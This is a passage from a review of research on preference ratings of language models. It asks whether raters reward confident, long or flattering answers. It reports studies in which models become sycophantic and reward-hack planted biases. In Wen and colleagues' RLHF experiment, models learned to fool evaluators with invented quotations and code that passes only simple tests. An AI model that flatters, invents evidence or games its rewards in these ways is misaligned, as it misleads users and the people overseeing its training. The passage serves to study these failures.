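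But the experiments can't separate shared good judgment from shared bias. In the rating model from the previous section, true quality and shared bias both carry over to a new rater, while individual error doesn't. Suppose every labeler slightly overrates long answers. A reward model would learn this from four of the groups and then predict the fifth group better. A stronger shared bias would therefore bring the two accuracy figures closer together and make the result look more reassuring.

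A much larger dataset shows that this can happen in practice. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* draws on about 50,000 votes by members of the public in Britain and the United States, who talked to two anonymous chatbots and picked the better one. Prolific's business is recruiting research participants, so it has an interest in showing that such votes are useful. The paper's best models predicted people's picks about 66% of the time, and they were just as accurate for raters who were absent from the training data. Yet the votes showed a shared preference for sycophantic (flattering or overly agreeable) answers. After adjustment for each chatbot's general strength, an answer one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 12% higher odds of winning, which raises its chance from 50% to 53% in an otherwise even match.

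Prolific also found good judgment in the same votes. An equally large advantage in substance, meaning how well the answer achieved the user's goal, raised the odds by 28%, and longer answers did slightly worse. AI judges scored both sycophancy and substance, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Without the adjustment for chatbot strength, the increase for sycophancy was 33%, and Prolific warns that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn this larger effect. Holding out raters didn't reveal the preference for sycophancy, because the held-out raters shared it.

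InstructGPT's two groups of labelers also lacked some of the same information. Neither group had written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers might misread what a customer wanted and usually couldn't see how the customer would use the answer. The researchers describe the experiment with held-out labelers as preliminary and call for tests with broader groups of users.

### Separate tests of truthfulness

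Besides collecting preferences, Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On customers' tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summarization, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People still marked the answers, but they judged whether a statement was true or appeared in the text, which leaves less room for taste. These results suggest that at least part of InstructGPT's advantage was real.

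The smallest model is an exception. Labelers preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of its own size. The difference may not mean much, but a developer who had looked only at preferences would have missed it.

A preference test also ranks two answers without showing whether either is good. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe it helps the brain leave its altered state, and later added that there was no hard evidence. GPT-3 replied that eating socks lets you taste the essence of enlightenment. A labeler would probably choose InstructGPT's answer, which would then count as a win despite its invented experts. The truthfulness tests can catch some such inventions, but about 57% of the prompts in OpenAI's dataset asked for open-ended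 writing or brainstorming, where there is often no correct answer to check against.

### Who evaluates models now

Recent reports describe a wider mix of evaluators, often in less detail than the OpenAI studies did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), a document about the model's testing and safety, has a short section on crowd workers. According to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogs companies' policies, Anthropic hires people through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last of which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. So the same kind of workforce supplies preferences and helps evaluate safety. The passage covers fair pay and safe working conditions, but not whether the same individuals do both jobs.

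Developers also use evaluations that don't depend on hired raters. Anthropic added a largely qualitative section on users' experiences to its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes tests with difficult prompts, a health benchmark, and mental health conversations in which simulated users try to provoke bad answers. OpenAI may well also run human comparisons of the same model. Developers can repeat a test with simulated users many times, but it doesn't show how a real person would react to the answers.

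In some research, human evaluators now mainly check AI judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind comparison by four AI judges and three internally recruited non-experts. One of the non-experts preferred the trained model in 77 of 150 pairs and the original in 15, and called the rest ties. The researchers present the comparison only as additional evidence that their automatic evaluations are reliable. It is reasonable evidence that people like the new answers, but a check by three non-experts can't rule out that they and the AI judges were swayed by the same things.

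Scale AI, which supplied labelers for all three OpenAI studies, also collects votes from people in their own conversations. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat application whose registered users can switch freely between models and occasionally compare two answers side by side. They can skip a comparison only before they see the answers, so that they can't avoid pairs they find hard or dull. These users know what they meant to ask, which InstructGPT's labelers often had to guess. But if they asked because they didn't know the answer, they may be no better than those labelers at spotting a wrong one.

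## Experiments on confident, long and agreeable answers

Evaluators may prefer a model's answers for their substance, their manner or both, and a developer can't tell which from a win rate. Researchers can find out by deliberately varying the manner and, ideally, comparing evaluators' preferences with a better-informed judgment of the same text. The evidence is strongest on the effect of confidence.

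### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some texts, they also instructed the models to write authoritatively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. Three separate groups of readers, recruited on Prolific, saw the prompt and the text but not this instruction. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked seven kinds of error, and the third rated how assertive and complex each text was. Because the instructions might also have changed how many errors the texts actually contained, the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts for each kind of error themselves.

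The results for factual errors, leaving out texts in which the model refused to answer, were as follows.

| Hidden instruction | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Texts with factual errors, according to the researchers | Lowest possible false approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

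As the texts became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer errors and the researchers reported more. The last column is based on the assumptions that the researchers' marks are correct and their sample is typical. Under these assumptions, crowdworkers accepted at least 91% of the wrong assertive texts and at least 43% of the wrong cautious ones, even if every text they marked as wrong was wrong.

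The researchers' figures are rough. Their percentages imply only 50 to 60 texts in each style, with factual errors in about 14 of the assertive texts and 6 of the cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could presumably recognize the styles. But the finding would hold even if all three styles had the same true error rate, because crowdworkers marked cautious texts as having errors about three times as often as assertive ones.

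Lack of information can't be the whole explanation. The researchers told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Crowdworkers also missed inconsistencies with the prompt, which they could have found without looking anything up. They found these in 8.5% of cautious texts and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 14.6% and 19.3%. Time was probably a factor. The researchers paid 60 pence for each pair of texts checked for errors, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair.

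Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but this is much weaker evidence of bias. In the rating model from the second section, the correlation could mean that b, the reward for assertiveness, is large. It could also appear when b is zero, if models write more assertively when they have a good answer, or if good answers seem more assertive to people. The cautious instruction also made some texts worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about it and described ordinary gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% of texts to 24%. Raters should score such answers lower regardless of tone. The comparison with the researchers' annotations avoids this problem because it supplies an estimate of true quality, at least for accuracy.

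The correlation of 0.53 between complexity and rated quality could be misleading on its own, because there is no sign that complex language made people overlook factual errors. Crowdworkers reported factual errors about equally often in complex and simple texts (4.4% and 5.1%), and the researchers found somewhat fewer in complex texts than in simple ones (18.6% and 25.0%). The crowdworkers did, however, overlook a lot of repetition in complex texts.

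Crowdworkers seem to have formed a general impression of each answer and let it affect every other judgment, so they may not have reasoned that a confident writer must be right. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong prompt. People rightly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. If a general impression does affect every judgment, asking evaluators separate questions about accuracy and style will only partly separate the two.

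*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) isolated the wording more completely by showing people hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...", and asking whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Each participant did this in English and in one other language, with 45 participants per language. Participants relied on confident openings 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge is a weaker sign of doubt. People tend to rely even more on a plain "The answer is..." than on emphatic certainty, which fits the earlier finding that judges mark down doubt without favoring emphasis.

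Confident wording therefore sways people across different groups and languages, but how much it does so varies a good deal. Whether it misleads them depends on the model. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered English multiple-choice questions in strongly confident wording, it was wrong 11% of the time, so trusting it was fairly sensible. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was wrong in 38% of such answers. GPT-4o was also slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, while the Llama models were about equally accurate whatever their wording.

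A model's stated confidence can also make people surer without making them much more accurate. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants. When participants saw only a model's answer, their accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.0% and their average confidence from 66.7% to 77.7%. When they also saw how confident the model was, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 62.4% to 69.9%, but confidence rose from 68.5% to 84.5%. An evaluator who saw the model's confidence would probably feel less need to check its answer.

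Confidence can be useful information when a model expresses it selectively. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had a model explain its answer to each question in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. American participants then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Confident wording raised their estimates strongly. When the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability for its answer, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw the model's default explanations. If training teaches a model to sound sure of everything, evaluators are left trusting confident wording that no longer helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

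### Length

The same experiment provides some of the cleanest evidence on length. Each participant saw a question once, in one style, but different participants saw different styles, so Steyvers and colleagues could compare reactions to the same answer with different explanations. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones. The shortest version had about nine words and stated only the answer and how sure the model was.

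People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The data were 25 times as probable if longer explanations raise confidence as if they don't. But longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the short, nine-word explanations, they did so 57% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

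Not all of this is a bias toward word count, because a longer explanation contains more reasons, and good reasons ought to raise confidence. But these participants couldn't tell good reasons from bad ones. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People who know the subject may benefit more from a long explanation.

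Expertise doesn't seem to remove the preference for length, though. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to compare legal documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had instructed the model to write at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time, but those documents were also usually longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the lower-level document to reverse which of the two was longer, usually making it the longer one. They estimate that about 66% of the higher-level documents' original advantage over chance was associated with length.

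If that share holds for the full set of comparisons, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 percentage points by which the better documents beat chance. That would also mean the lawyers slightly preferred the supposedly worse document when it was longer. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it.

However, Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, because good legal work often covers exceptions and competing readings, which takes space. Lengthening a document may therefore have improved it. The intended quality levels are also a weaker reference than a list of factual errors, since they depend on how well the model followed its instructions. The lawyers took a median of under two minutes per comparison, so some may well have used length as a shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

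In preference records collected before training, people often favor longer answers only slightly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that people preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project with hired labelers. The figure was 59.6% on the technical forum Stack Exchange, where the researchers inferred preferences from users' votes. Neither group strongly preferred longer answers, though the two groups are very different.

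The reward models magnified the preference for long answers. For WebGPT, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.72. RLHF lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for standard RLHF.

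The judges were language models that may favor length themselves, so this result may be weaker evidence against RLHF than it appears. Training on length also did more than add words. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the original model and picked the longest, AI judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average than the length-trained model's answers. Good answers in this setting didn't have to be long. When the researchers removed comparisons from the Stack Exchange data until longer answers had no advantage, training on the rest produced shorter answers than the original model's, and the judges preferred them to those from standard RLHF 57% of the time.

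Length preferences vary more between groups than the WebGPT and Stack Exchange figures suggest. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges against human annotators, reports that people favored longer responses most often in Hindi, judging the longer one more relevant 85.6% of the time. But longer answers did slightly worse in Prolific's HUMAINE votes, and Hosking and colleagues found that rated quality rose with length only until repetition became a problem. A new group of evaluators may therefore catch excess length, and a developer can also measure length without human ratings.

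### Agreement

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because agreeing with the user is often correct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) first showed that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants of 2023. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted a correct answer.

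To see whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had collected on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a model in which

chance that a person prefers A to B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ...).

Here φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight, estimated from the data. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons that weren't used to fit it, about as well as a much larger preference model (also called a reward model) trained on the same data.

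Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone predicted more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, which would raise it from 50% to 56% in an otherwise even contest. These effects can add up when training encourages several features at once. An answer with three features worth 6 points each would win an otherwise even contest 67% of the time.

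Like the correlation between assertiveness and quality, these weights don't prove bias, because users are often right and an answer that agrees with them is then correct. GPT-4's question also combined the user's beliefs with their "preferences", and a good assistant should respect a preference for vegetarian recipes, for example. The HUMAINE votes showed a similar lean toward agreeable answers, of about 3 points after adjustment, but there too AI judges decided what counted as sycophantic.

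In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, which they had checked and believed to be false, and imagined a user who states one and asks for comment. They paired a reply that corrected the user and explained why the statement was wrong with a reply that agreed persuasively. For the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, the agreeable reply claimed that NASA's cameras have filters that make the sun look white. Five crowdworkers had to choose the better reply in each pair without looking anything up.

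People usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The preference model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, choosing the agreeable reply 45% of the time on the hardest group. When the truthful reply merely disagreed, as in "That seems wrong to me", the preference model chose the agreeable reply 95% of the time across all misconceptions. The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the agreeable reply gave reasons and the truthful one didn't.

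The researchers produced the agreeable replies by instructing a model to "deceive and fool humans into believing incorrect statements", sampling 4,096 attempts per misconception, and using a preference model to select the best. The test therefore shows that people can fall for carefully selected falsehoods on subjects they can't check, but not how often normal training produces such falsehoods. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

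The experiment also doesn't isolate the pleasure of being told one is right, since the crowdworkers weren't the user who held the belief. The researchers expected this to make their judgments more reliable. An evaluator who held the belief might do worse, and some misconceptions are common enough for training raters and held-out evaluators to share them. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one possible remedy, but that would help only where most people choose the truthful answer.

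Optimizing for a preference model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model's feedback became more sycophantic and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of three kinds of sycophancy declined. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

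In a harsher test, the preference model chose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to mislead. On the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. Even a perfect selector would have picked one about 25% of the time, because no truthful reply was available in those cases. The preference model did better when the researchers began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for accuracy above all and the assistant agreed. Part of the problem was therefore what the preference model rewarded by default, since it could favor the truth more often without new training. Those defaults can't be attributed entirely to people's judgments, because Anthropic had trained this preference model on both human and AI judgments.

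## Training experiments in which the right answer is known

The persuasive falsehoods in the misconception test came from a model that researchers had told to deceive people. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF produces such answers when nobody asks for them. They chose tasks with answer keys so they could compare how often people approved a model's answers with how often the answers were right, before and after training. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether held-out evaluators can miss errors caused by training, but a later critique disputes how far its results apply to ordinary training.

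### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two choices, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was right. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The coding task used APPS, a collection of programming problems, and a program counted as right only if it passed all of a problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

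The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The team first trained them on good examples, then optimized each one against one of three rewards. For the reading task, the task-specific reward model learned from about 8,500 human verdicts on answers and arguments, collected for an earlier study. The general reward model learned from about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

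The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for code, so it ran a pilot study with its own evaluators and found that they usually wrote two or three simple tests per program. It then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest APPS tests for each problem. The coding evaluators are only loosely held out, because the team based the reward on their habits. This part of the experiment can show how training affects a model when the evaluators and the training signal share a weakness, but not how often separate groups of people share one. The reading evaluators had no such connection to the people whose judgments trained the reward models.

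The final evaluators were 35 readers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 programmers, who were students of computer science or electronic engineering and knew Python. The team had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, and dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a trial, especially readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one given with full confidence. The evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer. They were probably more careful than most paid raters, so carelessness is less likely to explain their mistakes.

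They were short of time, though. Programmers had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests. Readers had 3 minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read a whole passage.

### More approval without more right answers

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
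|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Code, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of right answers barely changed. On code, approval and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost exactly the same amount. With so little change in correctness, nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

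Before RLHF, the reading evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After training with the task-specific reward, they did worse than guessing. If about half the answers were right throughout, the figures imply that evaluators also approved right answers about 10 points less often than before. This means the arguments had become a worse guide to which answer was right, rather than evaluators simply becoming more trusting.

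The false approval rates come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so each comparison is between two wrong answers to the same question. There were about 100 such questions for each reward, which gives each percentage a margin of roughly 10 points. Increases of 18 to 24 points are too large to be chance, and most people contributed to them. The error rate rose for 71% to 76% of the readers and for 9 of the 10 programmers, although the result for programmers was only just statistically significant because there were so few of them.

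Evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's work either. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues compared the outputs and the evaluators' comments from before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. When asked about funding for open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. One evaluator responded, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

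The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't find the mistake by reading had to rely on their own tests, usually three to five, and the programs passed them. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's program failed the first one. One would expect this from a reward for passing simple tests.

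As a control, the team ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate went up much less than with the imperfect rewards. So reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make errors more convincing, and the flaws in the reward matter. On the reading task, part of the difference may be because the answer key rewarded only the choice of answer. The arguments therefore stayed poor, and many evaluators answered "not sure", which the team counted as withholding approval.

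### Did the programmers share errors with the reward?

On code, a programmer's verdict had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth. If programmers made independent errors, the product rule from the second section would give a correlation of 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24, between two programmers' verdicts. The actual correlation was 0.63.

The comparison is fair only if both correlations come from the same programs, and Wen and colleagues don't describe the sample. The programs that two people judged may have been unusually easy. But for independent errors to produce 0.63, each verdict would need a correlation of about 0.79 with the truth on those programs, far above 0.49. The programmers gave their verdicts on a five-point confidence scale, which isn't a problem in itself because the product rule also holds for graded ratings.

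A third correlation gives a better check. The training reward, which was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the programmers' verdicts. If the reward and the programmers made independent errors, this number couldn't exceed 0.49, because the rule multiplies 0.49 by the reward's correlation with correctness, which is at most 1. Wen and colleagues compare 0.59 and 0.49 directly, so the two figures very likely come from the same sample. The excess over 0.49 is fairly strong evidence that the programmers shared errors with the training reward.

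That is unsurprising, because the team designed the reward to imitate them. A correct program passes every test, so the reward errs only by approving wrong programs that handle the simple cases. Training makes those programs more common, and a programmer who runs a few simple tests will miss them too. Some of these shared errors may be minor, because the answer key counts a program as wrong even if it fails on only one obscure input.

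### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that the reward models were never given the passages and the model being trained was usually given only fragments. The experiment's code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text was enough to answer the question, and it judged the text insufficient in 88.6% of training cases and 86.4% of validation cases.

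The model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognize it, so training could improve only how the argument sounded. In the original experiment, the model's accuracy went from about 52% before training to about 50% after, roughly what guessing would achieve. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model picked the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model hadn't read the full passages either, but they had a tool that showed which quotations were genuine. Without that tool, an invented quotation could earn as much reward as a real one.

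In the critics' rerun, which added the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and reward hacking disappeared. The critics also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before choosing, and gave the reward model a new prompt with a warning not to trust unverified quotations. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the full passages were responsible for most of the improvement.

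The critics also report that reward hacking had already disappeared in this second run, but they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. If the reward rose while accuracy stayed near 50%, the model was still raising its score without giving better answers. The critics didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately, so it isn't clear which stopped accuracy from falling.

They also did not repeat the human evaluation. They argue that a model generally has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. This is plausible for falling accuracy, but the false approval rate can rise even while accuracy improves, as in the filtering example from the second section. The corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has checked whether people would notice those errors.

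However, fewer errors also mean less harm. After the original training with the general reward, roughly 35% of all answers were both wrong and approved. In the corrected version, that share could be at most 28%, even if people approved every error.

The authors' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the discussion forum LessWrong. They say they deliberately used flawed rewards to simulate flawed supervision. People with little time can't check a long article for every answer, so they consider a reward model without the passage realistic. They add that popular training software often truncates text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long passages as leading developers can. They didn't tell the model to deceive anyone or explicitly reward deception.

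A reader commenting on the same page objects that the paper presented its setup as ordinary practice, not as a deliberately flawed test case. The objection is fair, because the paper contrasts its setup with earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked, and it doesn't mention the missing passages. The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Raters often judge answers without opening the source, but that is no reason to hide the source from the model being trained. Hiding it took away that model's chance to earn approval by being right.

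The coding result holds up better, although the same code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

None of this changes the finding that the human evaluators, who were paid for accuracy and came from a different rater pool, approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers they saw on the reading task. The experiment is good evidence that answers optimized for one group's approval can fool new evaluators. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, and its percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial chatbots. It may reasonably represent what happens when questions are too hard for the model and raters can't check the answers. Such questions certainly occur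 in ordinary training, but they probably don't make up seven out of eight cases.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

A model can also win approval for its style without any training on human ratings. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT, mostly on conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated around 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

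The researchers were surprised by the quality too, until they ran more targeted tests. On factual knowledge and programming, the imitation models did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. One question asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, two reinforcement learning techniques. The imitation model's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the researchers marked it completely inaccurate. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss such errors because the answers sound confident and are well organized.

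When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings led to the same overall conclusions as the crowdworkers' ratings. A developer who distrusted the human ratings and checked them against GPT-4's would have been reassured.

The crowdworkers could still detect some differences in quality. Their ratings and the test scores both tended to rise when the researchers started from a larger model. Adding more imitation data left the ratings flat and didn't improve the test scores. The imitation models had also become better at following instructions, which a test of factual knowledge doesn't measure. The researchers had removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably, so the crowdworkers couldn't notice the models' weakness in programming.

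A false approval rate can't be calculated from the study because the ratings and the tests covered different questions. The study does show that models can copy style much more easily than knowledge. Much of that style came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

### Planted biases and AI judges

Researchers can switch a bias on or off in an AI judge, which they can't do with a human rater. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. One AI judge scores each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria). A second adds a bonus if the answer has a feature the researchers chose to reward, such as particular words, a three-part format, a friendly closing phrase or praise for itself. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see when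 the model being trained starts to get the bonus with answers that do worse on the rubric.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight such settings, and it exploited the bonus in six of them. The results below are for models trained to follow instructions. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Arena-Hard uses an AI judge to compare answers to general prompts.

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
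|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for a three-part format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The model that learned to praise itself did worst at following instructions but best with the Arena-Hard judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the planted features happen to match that judge's preferences. If so, this is a small-scale example of a held-out evaluator sharing a bias with the training signal.

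This is only a hypothesis. Arena-Hard may contain fewer prompts where exact instructions matter, and differences of a point or two on scores this low may be noise. In the models the team trained on health questions, self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.6 to 8.5, while the bonuses for particular words and friendly closings barely changed it. A judge that favors self-praise should probably have favored it there too.

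CHERRL also suggests that a model exploits a bias sooner when the favored feature already tends to appear in good answers. On the instruction tasks, the planted words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model began exploiting them around step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the model didn't begin exploiting it until about step 478. This pattern rests on six runs with one small model. If it holds more widely, the first biases to cause trouble will be the ones that raters have some reason for, like a preference for confidence or detail. Separate groups of raters are especially likely to share those biases.

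Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a developer changes the judge but keeps the instructions. They trained models on medical and science questions, using an AI judge that scored answers against a rubric for each question. Three stronger AI judges from different companies then checked the results.

The three new judges rechecked criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met. On medical questions, when the training judge was weak, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better evaluator can therefore expose reward hacking even with the same rubric.

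But the rubrics had flaws of their own. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the three new judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults.

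Mahmoud and colleagues had no answer key, and the AI judges may share biases, so the original model wasn't necessarily better. But the judges and the models were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal must come from the instructions. The same could happen with human evaluators who use the training raters' guidelines.

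## Preference records from different groups of raters

Researchers can use published preference records to check whether different groups of raters share a preference for agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the records of three groups of raters. Two groups leaned toward agreement and one hardly did, but none reliably rejected unwarranted agreement.

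The three groups rated answers under very different conditions. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Sharma and colleagues found in these workers' records that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs helped predict which one people chose. Visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on answers to their own prompts. The third group rated answers for Community Alignment, a dataset Meta collected to study differences in values.

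*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons were not in English. The annotators went through training and attention tests, chose among four answers each time, and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Anthropic's records contain about 169,000 comparisons from only 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each, so a few people's habits could affect the records a good deal.

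### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Because users are often right, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, grade the answers in two steps. It first classified each of the user's claims as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values, or unverifiable, and noted how open the user seemed to criticism and how much harm a mistake could do. It then placed the answer on a seven-point scale from a strong challenge (0) to explicit agreement (6). The grader used both steps to decide whether the answer had agreed with something that should have been questioned.

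In one of the study's examples, a user whose landlord ignored black mold for six months wants to destroy the landlord's ratings with reviews from multiple accounts. The user deserves sympathy, but a model shouldn't go along with the fake reviews. A model can also agree with a user without saying so, for instance by drafting a document that exaggerates the user's qualifications.

Three of the researchers tested the grader by labeling 299 answers themselves. They discussed their disagreements, and the grader matched the final majority on 275 answers, or 92%. In all 24 other cases, the grader flagged unwarranted agreement and the majority didn't. Five experienced annotators and the researchers also settled together on labels for 99 further examples, and the grader matched 92.9% of them.

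The main result is an agreement margin:

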